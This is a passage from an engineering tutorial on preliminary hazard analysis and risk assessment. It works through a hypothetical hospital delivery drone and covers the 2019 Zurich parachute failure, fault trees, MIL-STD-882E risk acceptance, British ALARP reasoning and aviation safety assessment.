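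Likelihood is harder to judge, because attackers don't strike at random and can wait for the day the crane goes up. They can also defeat several safeguards at once. If the height sensor and the flight software both accept updates over the same radio link, one intruder could disable both, and a design that seemed to have an independent safeguard would have none. The control categories help a little. Software that carries safety information can't be in category 5, so the team can't treat the radio link as irrelevant to safety.

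Security engineers have also borrowed from hazard analysis. In *Model-Based Risk Assessment for Cyber Physical Systems Security* (2020), Tantawy, Erradi and colleagues started with the physical hazards of a simulated chemical reactor run by real industrial controllers. Their hazard sheet listed an overflow that could kill two or more people, with a dike as protection, and overheating that could kill ten or more, with no independent protection. They then worked back through the network to find attacks that could cause each event, and tested them.

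They took the starting point from safety work, along with the columns for causes, consequences and existing protection. A team that starts with a list of vulnerable computers can't tell which break-in could kill ten people. The borrowing also extends to individual rows. Sulaman and colleagues describe "threat modes", such as an attacker posing as a measuring device, alongside ordinary failure modes. For the aircraft, the attacker would pose as a height sensor.

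### Components that learn from data

Suppose the team now adds a camera and a machine-learning model that recognises cranes and steers around them. Engineers train such a model on examples instead of writing rules for it, and its behaviour depends on the numbers that training produces. MIL-STD-882E counts data as part of software, so the control categories and criticality index apply to the model too. But reading the code, which index 1 requires, will reveal little about which cranes the model will miss. By October 2024 a Department of Defense working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard and was considering whether to revise it.

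Unfamiliar inputs are the most obvious hazard. If the training pictures showed yellow cranes in daylight, the model may not recognise a crane wrapped in white sheeting on a foggy morning. Any list of the aircraft's functions would include "detect obstacles", and "missing command" covers the failure, but the team still has to work out which scenes could cause it. Hong and colleagues recommend treating the model as an unreliable component and designing safeguards around it. The team should therefore keep the height sensor, and it shouldn't count the crane detector as an interlock for H3 until it has evidence of the conditions in which the detector works.

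How much this matters depends on what the model controls. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three learned systems, including one that warns clinicians of sepsis in premature babies and one that sets insulin doses with no human in the loop. STPA's four steps worked for all three, but needed adapting because the systems differed in how opaque and autonomous they were. The insulin controller would probably be in category 1 of the military scheme unless something independent could stop a wrong dose, whereas the sepsis system leaves the final decision to a clinician.

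*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) introduces DeepSTPA, which extends STPA by including the development process in the control structure, so that decisions made while building the model also count as control actions. In a comparison by its developers, DeepSTPA found more hazards than ordinary STPA but was more complex and took longer.

Open-ended instructions make the list of functions impossible to complete. The aircraft has few functions as long as it flies fixed routes. If hospital staff could type "take this to the other site, but keep away from the school and hurry", nobody could list in advance everything it might be told to do. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for household robots by starting from the physical properties of the things mentioned in an instruction. In one example, a robot carries hot soup near a playing child. If the child darts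 in front of it, an emergency stop would prevent a collision but could spill the soup and scald the child. The resulting requirement limits how sharply the robot may brake when it carries something hot.

Their system used a language model to expand 48 starting scenarios into 365 hazard scenarios. Human raters and another language model both judged its output better than that of simpler prompts, which is evidence that the hazard descriptions improved but not that accidents would decrease. The system still relies on a list, since experts wrote the rules about physical properties, and the experiments combined at most three risk factors at a time. A list of properties should go out of date more slowly than a list of functions, because new instructions often involve familiar things such as heat, weight and children.

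A list of functions doesn't show the hazard of retraining, because the functions stay the same. A new version of the crane detector might do better in fog and worse at dusk. Hong and colleagues analyse a change of model version as a control action, with data scientists as the controller, and ask what happens if they upgrade too early or too late. Their example is a harmless app that recommends hiking trails, but the same analysis applies to the crane detector. An early upgrade might put an untested detector over the town, and a late one might keep a detector with a known blind spot in service. The hazard log should therefore record which model version the evidence for H3 refers to, and any new version should reopen the row, even if the rest of the software is unchanged.

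## Choosing controls and moving to a full risk assessment

The team has scored H1, loss of lift over people, at 1C, a High risk, and now has to decide what to do about it. It is easy to suggest controls, such as a parachute, a siren, a different route or better training. It is harder to choose between them, turn the choice into something a supplier can build and a tester can check, and find out whether it works when other things are going wrong.

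### The order of precedence

The Department of Defense ranks five kinds of control from most to least effective and calls this ranking the system safety design order of precedence. Contractors must use it when they propose controls in a preliminary hazard analysis. Here is the ranking, with examples for two of the aircraft's hazards.

| Step | H1: Loss of lift over people | H2: Battery fire while charging |
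|---|---|---|
| 1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing another design or material | Send the samples by van | Use a battery that can't catch fire, if one can power the aircraft |
| 2. Change the design so that the mishap is less likely or less severe | Fly along the river | Keep the spare batteries in another building |
| 3. Add an engineered feature or device | Parachute | Charger that cuts out when a cell overheats |
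| 4. Add a warning device | Siren that sounds as the aircraft falls | Smoke alarm |
| 5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | No flights during the street market | Set aside any battery that has had a hard landing |

Controls lower in the table mostly depend on more people doing the right thing at the right moment. A river route protects the high street whether or not anyone pays attention, but a siren only helps people who hear it, understand it and have time to move. The department advises against relying on step 5 alone for mishaps in the top two severity categories.

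Revision C of the standard had only four steps, and the Department of Defense called the first one "design for minimum risk". Revision E separates eliminating a hazard from reducing its risk, which makes it harder to skip the question of whether the hazard has to exist. Elimination is still a goal rather than an absolute duty, so if it isn't feasible, the programme should reduce the risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow. If a van would be too slow for urgent samples, the team can record that and move down the table. The team can also combine steps, and probably should for H1.

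### A parachute that failed over Zurich

In a real accident very similar to H1, controls from steps 3 and 4 both failed. On 9 May 2019, a four-rotor drone with a maximum weight of 13.2 kg was flying back empty after delivering blood samples to the University of Zurich, according to the Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board's *Final Report No. 2390*. About a minute after take-off it began to vibrate heavily, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. When its motion sensors disagreed too much, the automatic safety system stopped the motors and released the parachute. A sharp edge on the airframe cut the parachute's cord, and the drone fell about 100 metres into a wood where children were playing. Nobody was hurt. A buzzer was sounding, but neither the children nor their two teachers, about 50 metres from the crash, heard it.

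The order of precedence is a rule of thumb about kinds of control, so a team can't use it to judge whether a particular parachute is any good. The manufacturer later covered the edge with steel, added a second cord, fitted a louder siren and reduced the maximum speed by a fifth. The board also wanted a drone that could keep flying after a rotor failed, which is a step 2 control and would prevent some falls instead of softening them.

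ASTM's *Standard Specification for Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Parachutes* already addressed the cord problem. It had been available since September 2018, eight months before the crash, and it prohibited sharp edges that could cut the cords. In 1969, Ericson had recommended looking for such documents. Safety engineers should find the standards that apply and point designers to the relevant parts, so that nobody has to guess or reinvent an existing requirement.

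A parachute system can also cause falls, because it usually stops the motors before it opens. In January 2019 a short circuit cut the power to the satellite navigation of a nearly identical drone, which then came down by parachute on Lake Zurich. Swiss Post, whose laboratory samples it was carrying, said the safety mechanisms had worked flawlessly, but the investigators were less satisfied because the drone had still been flying stably and might have been able to land under power. The hospital aircraft is assumed to lose lift from other causes once in 10,000 flight hours. If a faulty trigger stopped its motors equally often, the number of falls would double. The team should therefore search for hazards again after adding each control, and give false activation a separate entry in the table.

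### Writing a requirement that someone can test

A requirement for a parachute is more useful if it specifies what the parachute must do and how the team will check that it does. "Fit a parachute" alone isn't much use, because a parachute with a weak cord would satisfy it.

| Requirement | Check |
|---|---|
| Opens automatically after any loss of lift at 30 metres or higher | Flight test |
| Works in at least 95 percent of activations | 59 activations in a row without a failure |
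| Slows the fully loaded aircraft to 5 metres per second or less | Measured descents |
| Has no sharp edge within reach of the cord | Inspection of every airframe |

The department wants checks to confirm both that a control is present (verification) and that it is effective (validation). It accepts analysis, testing, demonstration and inspection. The Zurich drone had a parachute, so it would have passed a check for presence alone.

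The number of activations a team must test without a failure depends on the reliability it wants to show and the confidence it needs. Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) document *Means of compliance with SORA M2 (medium robustness)* (2023), an applicant shows that a parachute for softening a drone crash is 90 percent reliable with at least 30 successful activations and no failures. A parachute that was only 90 percent reliable would pass a 30-activation test about 4 percent of the time. To show 95 percent reliability with roughly the same confidence, the team needs 59 successes. EASA also forbids repeating a failed test until the applicant has analysed the cause. Without that rule, a supplier could repeat the test until the parachute passed by chance.

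The descent speed looks precise, but it leaves out the wind. A 12 kg aircraft descending at 5 metres per second hits the ground with

½ × 12 × 5² = 150 joules

of energy, which is within the 175 joules that EASA accepts as one way to show a 90 percent reduction in lethality. Under EASA's *Means of compliance with SORA M2 (high robustness)* (2024), a proposal for devices that claim to reduce the risk by 99 percent, applicants must add the speed at which the wind carries the aircraft sideways. In a wind of 8 metres per second the energy becomes

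½ × 12 × (5² + 8²) = 534 joules

so the requirement needs a maximum wind speed, and the operating rules need the same one.

A requirement that sets an energy limit also has to define what the limit measures, because a figure like "80 joules" alone invites dispute. The Swiss investigators criticised the Zurich drone because even under a working parachute it would have hit the ground with far more than 80 joules, which they treated as the customary limit for fatal injuries. In a reply published with the Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board's *Safety recommendation no. 587* (2023), the Swiss aviation regulator objected that the 80 joules refer to the energy transferred to a person, not the energy of the falling drone. The regulator seems to be right about the rule, since EASA treats an impact of 175 joules as roughly equivalent to a transfer of 80.

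### Target risk

Each control gets a target risk, the risk level the programme plans to reach once the controls are in place. The preliminary scores included a rough guess that a parachute would prevent nine in ten deaths. With the 95 percent requirement, the parachute fails in 5 percent of falls:

0.0025 × 0.05 = 0.000125 deaths per aircraft life

The code changes from 1C to 1D, so the target risk is Serious. This assumes that an aircraft descending under an open parachute kills nobody. If one in a hundred people hit by the slowed aircraft died, that would add about 0.00005, and the code would still be 1D.

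A better parachute is unlikely to reduce H1 to Medium. It would have to fail less than once in 2,500 activations, and the team would need about 7,500 successful tests to show that. If the hospitals want a risk below Serious, they will also need controls from higher up the table, such as the river route.

The target is only a plan, so the log should still show the aircraft's current risk as High until the parachute has passed its tests. The department has a separate field for "event risk", the risk of a particular configuration during a particular event, such as a test flight. If a prototype flies with an untested parachute, the parachute should not lower the event risk recorded for that flight.

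### How a full risk assessment differs

Many standards define risk assessment as identifying risks, analysing them, and evaluating whether they are acceptable. By that definition, a preliminary hazard analysis is one of the early techniques of risk assessment, so it is more useful to compare it with the full risk assessment that comes later, when there is a design to examine.

| | Preliminary hazard analysis | Full risk assessment |
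|---|---|---|
| Question | What could cause harm, and what should the design include to prevent it? | How large is the risk with the controls in place, and is it acceptable? |
| Inputs | Sketches, intended use, records of similar systems | Detailed drawings, code, procedures, test results, failure data |
| Level of detail | Subsystems and functions | Individual parts, commands and tasks |
| Likelihood | A rough level, often from judgement | An estimate built up from evidence about each cause |
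| Combined failures | Usually one chain of events per row | A model of how failures combine, including shared causes |
| Uncertainty | A plausible range for the score | Ranges for the inputs, carried through to the result |
| Output | Hazard table, initial and target risks, first requirements | Risk estimates, evidence that controls work, a judgement on acceptability |
| Effort | Fairly short, and dependent on the group's experience | Long, and dependent on detailed knowledge of the design |
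| Decision | Which design to pursue and what to study next | Whether to put the system into service |

A preliminary analysis is still preliminary when it includes arithmetic. The team multiplied several numbers to score H1, but they had assumed all of them. A full assessment can include verbal judgements where there is no data, as long as it traces the causes through and explains the basis for those judgements.

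### The analyses that come next

The Department of Defense describes four further tasks that build on the preliminary analysis. For the parachute, they would work like this:

- **System requirements hazard analysis (Task 203).** The contractor turns the proposed controls into design requirements, decides how to verify each one, and checks at design reviews that it has reached the specifications and test plans. This is where the 95 percent requirement gets its 59 tests.
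- **Subsystem hazard analysis (Task 204).** Engineers examine one subsystem in detail, including human errors and single failures that could disable it. Looking at the parachute's cord, release and trigger, they would have a good chance of noticing a sharp edge.
- **System hazard analysis (Task 205).** They look at how the subsystems affect each other, including failed safety devices and common cause failures, in which one event disables several things at once.
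- **Operating and support hazard analysis (Task 206).** They study what people do with the system, such as repacking the parachute or approaching a wreck. The Zurich drone had no label to warn rescuers about its parachute.

Tasks 204 and 205 also require the contractor to check whether the controls have created new hazards. The department generally does not prescribe a technique, but the programme manager must approve the choice. The U.S. Air Force's examples of techniques at its Arnold test complex include failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault trees.

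One line in an FMEA of the parachute might list "cord breaks", with a sharp edge as the cause and an unbraked fall as the effect. According to the National Academies' *Illustrative Risk Analysis Methods*, FMEA requires detailed knowledge of the system, and estimating the reliability of every component can be slow and expensive. It normally leaves out human actions, interactions between systems and common cause failures. An FMEA might therefore list "motors lose power" and "parachute release loses power" separately, without anyone noticing that the same battery supplies both.

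An event tree starts from one failure and works forwards through what could follow. If an aircraft loses lift, for example, the tree branches on whether the parachute opens, whether someone is underneath, and whether that person survives. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of its outcome. But each probability depends on what has already happened, and each split usually allows only success or failure, so a parachute that half opens is awkward to include.

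A fault tree works in the opposite direction and is good at exposing shared causes, if the people drawing it know the system well enough to include them. The National Academies compare it to a photograph because it can't represent how events depend on time. For example, the parachute needs time to open, so losing lift at 10 metres is a different problem from losing it at 80 metres. The team would need separate trees, or another method, for take-off and landing.

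### The shared power failure

Suppose the team draws a fault tree for "aircraft falls without an open parachute". In the preliminary analysis, this outcome required two separate failures, with the aircraft losing lift and then the parachute not working. While drawing the tree, an engineer finds that the flight battery also powers the parachute's release. If the battery's connector comes loose, the rotors stop and the parachute stays in its container.

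The aircraft loses lift an average of 0.5 times in its life. We assume that a power failure like this causes 10 percent of those losses, and that the parachute still works in 95 percent of the others.

| Cause of the fall | Falls per aircraft life | Parachute fails | Falls without a parachute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared power failure | 0.05 | Always | 0.05 |
| Everything else | 0.45 | 5 percent | 0.0225 |
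| Total | 0.5 | 14.5 percent | 0.0725 |

The parachute now fails in 14.5 percent of falls instead of 5 percent. The risk becomes

0.0025 × 0.145 ≈ 0.00036 deaths per aircraft life

which is nearly three times the first estimate of 0.000125. More than two thirds of the falls without a parachute come from the shared power failure, although it causes only a tenth of all falls.

This changes what the team should spend money on. Without the tree, the team might well have bought a parachute with half the failure rate, which would have reduced the risk only from about 0.00036 to 0.00031. Giving the existing parachute its own small battery would bring the risk back to 0.000125, provided the new battery was reliable enough to keep the 5 percent figure.

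The risk matrix wouldn't have helped, since all of these figures have the code 1D. The 59 activations might not have found the problem either. If the testers charged the flight battery before every test, the parachute could pass all 59 and still fail whenever the battery caused the fall.

EASA requires applicants to list the probable malfunctions that could crash the aircraft and justify how the parachute would still activate in each one. The analysis should aim to show that no failure can both bring the aircraft down and stop the parachute from working properly. ASTM defines an autonomous trigger as one that is independent of any flight-critical system. Ericson's rule that no single failure may both arm and ignite a missile's explosive was based on the same idea. The team should add a similar independence requirement to its list.

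A careful reader could have caught this from the preliminary analysis, without a fault tree. The first trigger in the row for H1 is vibration loosening the battery connector, which would also disable the parachute. If such power failures caused half of all lift losses instead of a tenth, the parachute would fail 52.5 percent of the time. The risk would be about 0.0013 and the code would be 1C again, the same as without a parachute. So whenever a team proposes a control, it should reread the row and check whether any of the listed causes could disable the control too.

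Even professionals can easily miss the assumption of independence. To argue for drones with more rotors, the Swiss investigators assumed that each motor and its propeller fail once in 1,600 hours. They calculated that a four-rotor drone, which can't fly after losing one rotor, would fail completely every 400 hours. A six-rotor drone, which in their simplified calculation fails only after losing two, would do so every 85,333 hours. Their conclusion that six rotors are safer is reasonable, but the 85,333-hour figure assumes that the rotors fail independently. If just 1 percent of rotor failures also disabled a second rotor, perhaps because a broken blade hit its neighbour, the drone would have a double failure about every 20,000 hours, about four times as often.

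### Probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment combines these techniques. Analysts identify the sequences of events that could end in a serious accident, estimate the probability of each step, and carry the uncertainty through to the final result. In a nuclear power plant, they look for sequences that could damage the reactor core, so that engineers can see where an extra safety measure would reduce the risk most.

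For H1, the team could replace the assumed 10 percent share of lift losses caused by the power failure with a range. With a range of 2 to 30 percent, the risk would be between about 0.00017 and 0.00084 deaths per aircraft life. The upper figure is almost five times the lower one, so it would be worth testing the connector under vibration before debating anything else. The real uncertainty is wider because the other inputs also need ranges, especially the chance of hitting a person.

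This works best when engineers can divide a system into parts with known failure rates, which they can't do with the machine-learning crane detector proposed for H3. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that methods based on component failures are insufficient for modern AI systems, because their decision rules are opaque and can change with retraining. It suggests estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and documenting the reasoning and assumptions behind each estimate. That is sensible, but it brings the analysis closer to the rough levels of a preliminary table, and a detailed model that depends on a guess may look more certain than it is.

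### When a preliminary analysis is enough

Not every row deserves a fault tree. A porter might strain their back lifting the 12 kg aircraft onto its pad, and the obvious control is a trolley. Nobody needs to model the trolley's failure modes. A preliminary analysis is probably enough for a hazard if all of these are true:

- the worst credible outcome is a minor injury or a modest loss, or the designers have eliminated the hazard
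- the controls are familiar, and experience with them applies to this use
- no control depends on another system that might fail at the same time
- the decision would be the same anywhere in the plausible range of likelihood
- no contract, regulator or standard requires more.

The back strain passes. H1 fails on almost every line because it can kill, the parachute is new to this aircraft, a single power failure could disable it, and the plausible risk level ranges from Serious to High. For H2, the answer depends on where the batteries are charged. A shed far from the wards may need little more than the hazard table, but a charging room beneath a ward needs a proper fire assessment.

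EASA similarly adjusts the amount of work to the operation, using a scale called the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL). At the two lowest levels, an appraisal of the parachute's design and installation is enough. From level III upwards, the parachute has to be part of a safety assessment of the whole system. This seems proportionate, but EASA uses the level that applies after the operator has taken credit for the parachute, so claiming that credit could reduce how closely anyone has to examine the parachute. In its 2024 proposal, EASA acknowledges that a large credit also lowers the requirements for the rest of the aircraft, so it wants strict criteria. It also warns against treating a parachute as an alternative to a safe and reliable design. A cautious team would base the depth of analysis on the risk without the parachute.

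### Passing it off as the full assessment, or never updating it

Suppose a hospital manager sees a row that reads "parachute, 95 percent reliable, 1D" and approves flights over the town. The 95 percent is the reliability the team intends to require from a supplier. Nobody has tested it or checked for shared failures. The manager thinks the risk is 0.000125 deaths per aircraft life, but the shared battery makes it nearly three times that, and a defective cord could make it twenty times. The simplest protection is to label every number in the log as assumed, required or measured. The U.S. Air Force supplement also requires analysts to keep any necessary assumptions conservative and to justify them.

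The Zurich crash shows how much a row like that can leave out. Afterwards, the Swiss regulator required regular inspections and a review of the parachute's design against the ASTM standard, and a third party validated the parachute before flights resumed. The investigators did not examine the manufacturer's hazard analyses, so it is unclear whether more analysis beforehand would have caught the sharp edge. But a review of the cord and its attachment belongs in a full assessment, and it would have cost less before the crash.

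A correct analysis can also become wrong within a few months. The Zurich drone had three motion sensor units, but its software could use only two at a time. During test flights in January 2019, units 1 and 3 gave similar vibration readings and unit 2 differed, so choosing 1 and 3 was reasonable, as the investigators accepted. On the day of the crash, unit 3 was the one that differed. With only two units to compare, the software couldn't determine which was wrong, and it shut down the motors. A team that had recorded only "redundant sensors" as a control would have had no reason to revisit the choice of units.

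The Department of Defense requires contractors to update the subsystem, system and operating analyses as necessary after design changes. Task 202, which covers the preliminary analysis, contains no such instruction, although a programme that stops at that analysis still has a general duty to manage risk over the system's life.

A small design change could undo a control on the hospitals' aircraft. Suppose that six months after the team gives the parachute its own battery, an engineer removes it to save weight and reconnects the release to the flight battery. The parachute still passes its tests, and the risk is still recorded as 1D. Someone will notice the problem only if the hazard log links H1 to the requirement for a separate battery and the engineer has to check that link before changing the wiring.

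## Meeting defence standards

Suppose the two hospitals belong to the US Army, which buys the blood-sample aircraft from an outside supplier. If the contract cites MIL-STD-882E without naming any tasks, the supplier must follow only Sections 3 and 4, which contain the definitions and general requirements. The Army has to name Task 202 in the contract to require a preliminary hazard analysis.

The Army's own engineers have less choice. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) explains that the Department of Defense's instruction on engineering defence systems, *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), requires each programme's lead systems engineer to apply the MIL-STD-882E method to hazards. Programme managers had a similar duty under a 2008 instruction, according to Department of Defense slides from 2012. These instructions govern the department's staff, while the supplier's duties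 come from the contract.

### What the contract should specify

Even without Task 202, the supplier must keep a hazard log, but the minimum log in Section 4 has no field for causal factors. The supplier could record H1, loss of lift over people, with its scores and a parachute as the control, without mentioning the loose battery connector that could disable both the rotors and the parachute. Section 4 also sets no deadline for a first analysis, so the supplier could choose the battery before looking for hazards.

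Naming one task doesn't bring in the others, because each description covers only its own work. For the aircraft, the Army should put the following in its request for proposals and its statement of work:

- the title, number and date of the standard, including any change notice
- Task 202 by number, and any other task it wants, such as Task 101, whose hazard log does include causal factors
- every detail that the chosen task marks "(R)" for required, which in Task 101 includes the engineering disciplines to cover
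- any risk definitions or matrix that differ from the standard's
- the report format, for which the department has a template, DI-SAFT-80101
- a delivery date before the choice between designs, and the exposure to use for likelihood.

The last item is practical advice that is not on the standard's list. Bidders may also propose dropping a task if they give reasons, so an Army buyer should check whether the cheapest bid omits Task 202.

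A supplier can't change the risk matrix on its own. The Department of Defense requires formal approval under the policy of the relevant military service or agency, and the new version has to derive from the standard's tables. Outside approval is a sensible safeguard because the matrix also determines who has to sign for each risk. An organisation can also tailor the standard once for many contracts, as the military's Space and Missile Systems Center (SMC) did in a 20-page document.

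### Who may accept a risk

Before a programme exposes anyone to a known hazard, an official has to accept the risk. Conference slides from the NDIA, the US defence industry's association, list the levels of risk acceptance.

| Risk level | Who accepts it | Must the users' representative agree? |
|---|---|---|
| High | Component acquisition executive, the top acquisition official of a service or agency | Yes |
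| Serious | Programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes | Yes |
| Medium | Programme manager | No |
| Low | Programme manager | No |

The slides take these levels from an older version of DoDI 5000.02. The current edition of MIL-STD-882E refers instead to the "applicable" instructions in the 5000 series, so a programme should confirm the levels there, though they have probably not changed much. The Air Force's *AFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AFLCMCSUP* (2023), a supplement for its Life Cycle Management Center, provides for a database of High and Serious risks that acquisition executives and programme executive officers have accepted.

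When a system enters service, officials should accept its current risk, which may be higher than the target. If the Army wants to start flights before the parachute's 59 test activations are complete, it has to ask the acquisition executive to accept the risk, because H1 is still High.

Each acceptance covers one configuration of the system in stated operating conditions. If an engineer later removes the parachute's separate battery, the risk nearly triples but its level stays Serious. The standard calls for a new acceptance when a known hazard turns out to have a higher risk level, so that rule doesn't cover this change. To catch it, the acceptance record has to list the separate battery as part of the configuration.

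This arrangement has two weaknesses. A programme manager can accept a Medium risk without the users' formal agreement, which gives the manager a reason to prefer a score of Medium over Serious. The representative speaks for the military users, but nobody represents the pedestrians under the route. An Army programme flying over a town would do well to involve the local authority, although the standard doesn't require it.

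### Change 1 and civilian harm

The US Department of Defense issued Change 1 to MIL-STD-882E on 27 September 2023 as part of a plan to reduce civilian harm. Under the plan, safety reviews of future weapons were to cover features such as a pre-planned abort after launch or a warhead with an adjustable yield.

Hales quotes a new definition of civilian harm, which covers deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects from military operations during hostilities. Programmes should also consider, as far as practicable, effects on the services civilians depend on. The department added civilian harm to its examples of requirements that a programme must identify, put into its specifications and pass on to subcontractors. The paragraph containing these examples is in Section 4, so it applies even if the contract names no tasks.

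A missile team now has a stronger reason to include a row for civilians entering a building when a missile is already flying towards it. The obvious control is an abort command, which is much easier to provide for while the missile is still a concept. The change makes little difference to the blood-sample aircraft, because the accidental death of a pedestrian already counted as a mishap.

Weapons contracts need careful wording because the department's December 2023 policy definition, which DeLuca and Vega quote, omits the phrase about hostilities and excludes "mere inconveniences". The two presentations also number the new requirement differently, as 4.3.1.b in Hales and 4.4.1.b in DeLuca and Vega, so a contract citing it should use the number in the published standard.

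### The search for a replacement

In February 2021 the department decided to set up a working group to consider whether to revise MIL-STD-882E, cancel it or adopt a standard from outside government. US law requires federal agencies to use outside standards when that is lawful and practical.

The group identified 31 possible replacements and agreed on ten elements that any replacement had to have. Hales reports that only one candidate, SAE International's GEIA-STD-0010A, was worth a full evaluation, and that the group rejected it in December 2022. Its step-by-step method was similar to the military one, but it had no mandatory risk matrix or contractually binding language, and it had too little on hazard tracking and on who may accept risks. The department would also have had to buy copies.

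These are reasonable objections from an organisation that works through contracts. But the group was checking whether GEIA-STD-0010A could replace MIL-STD-882E, so its objections aren't evidence that GEIA-STD-0010A leads to worse hazard analyses. Several of the ten elements, such as a compatible matrix and binding language, come close to describing the existing standard, so an outside document was likely to fail.

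In March 2023 the department's standardisation council asked for two more pieces of work: a request for information to outside standards bodies and a list of gaps in MIL-STD-882E. The group expected the gap analysis to take two or three months from the end of May 2023. But the Department of Defense scheduled six meetings between August and October 2024 to review the 62 gaps identified, and by then it had not sent the request for information. If the council approved a revision, the Air Force would write revision F in stages and then decide what to put in revision G.

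Revision F of MIL-STD-882 doesn't seem to have appeared by mid-2026. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists Change 1 as the most current version, and a U.S. Air Force supplement dated 1 May 2026 still refers to MIL-STD-882E. A new contract should therefore cite MIL-STD-882E with Change 1, after a check that nothing newer has come out.

### The British procedure

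If the British Army were buying the aircraft, the main document in the contract would be Defence Standard 00-056, the Ministry of Defence's safety management requirements for its suppliers. The standard defines hazard identification as listing the hazards and accidents, and hazard analysis as examining them in detail. The ministry's project teams have their own procedure for early analysis, SMP04, which uses these definitions and combines a first pass at both activities under the name "preliminary hazard identification and analysis".

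On UK Ministry of Defence projects, the team does the preliminary hazard analysis during the concept stage so that the results can go into the outline business case, an early submission in the funding approval process. The results help the ministry choose between options, set the first safety requirements and estimate how much safety work the project will need. The project's safety committee must endorse the analysis by endorsing the hazard log and safety case reports.

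The required results also differ from those of Task 202, which has the American contractor assign each hazard an initial risk. The British team has to record hazards, accidents and the sequences that lead to them, and consider their likely impact, but the listed outputs don't include a score for each hazard. The ministry doesn't prescribe a technique, and thinks doing so is neither necessary nor desirable.

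Its checklist includes defences against common mode failure. That entry might have helped the aircraft's team notice early that the rotors and parachute shared a battery.

### A safety case instead of a matrix cell

The early analysis becomes part of the evidence for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. In the safety case report, the project team has to show that the hazard analysis was adequate and used suitable techniques. The team therefore has to explain why it believes its hazard table is complete.

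The central test in a British safety case is whether the team has reduced the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The idea comes from British law, where the usual reference is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a mining death. An organisation must take a safety measure unless the money, time and trouble involved are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Some risks are too high to tolerate, however much money, time or trouble it would take to reduce them.

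The aircraft's parachute shows how this works. Without it, a fleet of 20 aircraft would cause about 0.05 deaths over its life, and a parachute that works in 95 percent of falls would prevent 0.0475 of them. If we assume that preventing one death is worth £2 million, the benefit is

0.0475 × £2,000,000 = £95,000

or £4,750 per aircraft. If a parachute costs £3,000, the team has to fit it.

The team then has to ask what else it could do. With the parachutes, the fleet's expected deaths fall to 0.0025. Suppose a different route would halve that, a benefit worth about £2,500. If redrawing the route costs £1,000, the team should do it. If the new route is longer and needs £250,000 of bigger batteries, the cost is 100 times the benefit, and the team can probably justify keeping the current route. The American code is 1D with either route, so the matrix alone gives the team no reason to make even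 the cheap change.

In practice, the American and British systems overlap. American programmes also have to reduce risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow, and British projects can use a matrix to sort their hazards. The systems differ more in what makes the remaining risk acceptable. The US Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate official is willing to accept without further controls. Under ALARP, the project also has to show why the next control isn't worth its cost, and outsiders can check and dispute that argument.

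ALARP doesn't solve the problem of missing data. The £4,750 benefit assumes a 1 percent chance that a falling aircraft hits someone. If the true figure is 0.1 percent, the benefit drops to £475, and the £3,000 parachute costs about six times as much as it's worth. Counting the people under the route would therefore help a British team as much as an American one. The law also sets no fixed ratio for "grossly disproportionate", so two reasonable people could disagree about whether to fit the parachute.

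### The draft international standard

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) is writing a standard for complex defence systems, IEC 63187-1. It circulated a draft, *Systems engineering* (2025), for a vote that closed on 28 November 2025, and a European standards catalogue gives 4 April 2027 as the publication date. The draft is marked as subject to change and not to be used for reference, so it doesn't belong in a contract yet.

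The draft mainly covers hazards that come from what a system does or fails to do. It leaves out hazards from what the system is made of, where more detailed product standards cover them. The reasoning is that complex systems can behave in unintended ways when their parts interact, and that traditional approaches concentrate too much on local hazards. The IEC also wants engineers to look for hazards repeatedly, at each level of the system, as part of ordinary systems engineering.

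Under the draft, an early analysis would give more weight to functions and less to energy sources. H3, the wrong altitude command, is the kind of hazard the draft addresses. Deliberate attacks would also be in scope where they affect safety, so a team could not justify leaving false navigation signals to the security department. The draft also has a "measure of importance" for hazards and for the safety requirements that deal with them. The requirement to state what each altitude is measured from would then have its own grade, which could help keep it in place when someone wants to simplify the software.

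The IEC draft wouldn't replace the methods in Task 202. The IEC leaves techniques such as fault trees and STPA to other documents, so a team would still have to choose how to find its hazards. This also makes the draft an unlikely substitute for MIL-STD-882E, since the American working group's ten essential elements include coverage of hazard analyses for hardware, software and people. IEC representatives briefed the group on the project in April 2023.

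The draft's scope could also leave part of a hazard at the hospitals unaddressed. H2, a damaged battery catching fire on a shelf, would mostly fall to battery standards because the danger comes from the battery's materials. Those standards may cover the cell and the charger, but they won't account for the storeroom being underneath a ward.

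## Meeting aviation and space standards

Civil aircraft certification starts with a functional hazard assessment rather than a step called "preliminary hazard analysis". The assessment considers how each function of the aircraft and its systems could be lost or go wrong. Engineers classify each failure by severity but don't estimate its likelihood. The severity class determines how unlikely the designers have to make the failure.

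SAE International, an engineering standards body, published the two usual guides on 20 December 2023. The *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), known as ARP4761A, cover the safety analyses. The *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), known as ARP4754B, cover the design process around them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises the methods as valid, but neither guide is law, and a manufacturer may propose other methods.

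### The sequence of assessments

The process starts with the whole aircraft and works down to its systems, then works back up once there is a finished design to check. The following example applies it to an airliner's wheel brakes.

| Assessment | Question for the wheel brakes |
|---|---|
| Aircraft functional hazard assessment | What happens if the aircraft can't slow down on the ground? |
| Preliminary aircraft safety assessment | Which systems should share the job of slowing it, and could one failure disable them all? |
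| System functional hazard assessment | What happens if the brakes fail completely, fail on one side or come on by themselves? |
| Preliminary system safety assessment | How many separate hydraulic supplies do the brakes need, and how reliable must each one be? |
| System safety assessment | Do the finished brakes meet those requirements? |
| Aircraft safety assessment | Does the finished aircraft meet the requirements from the first two steps? |

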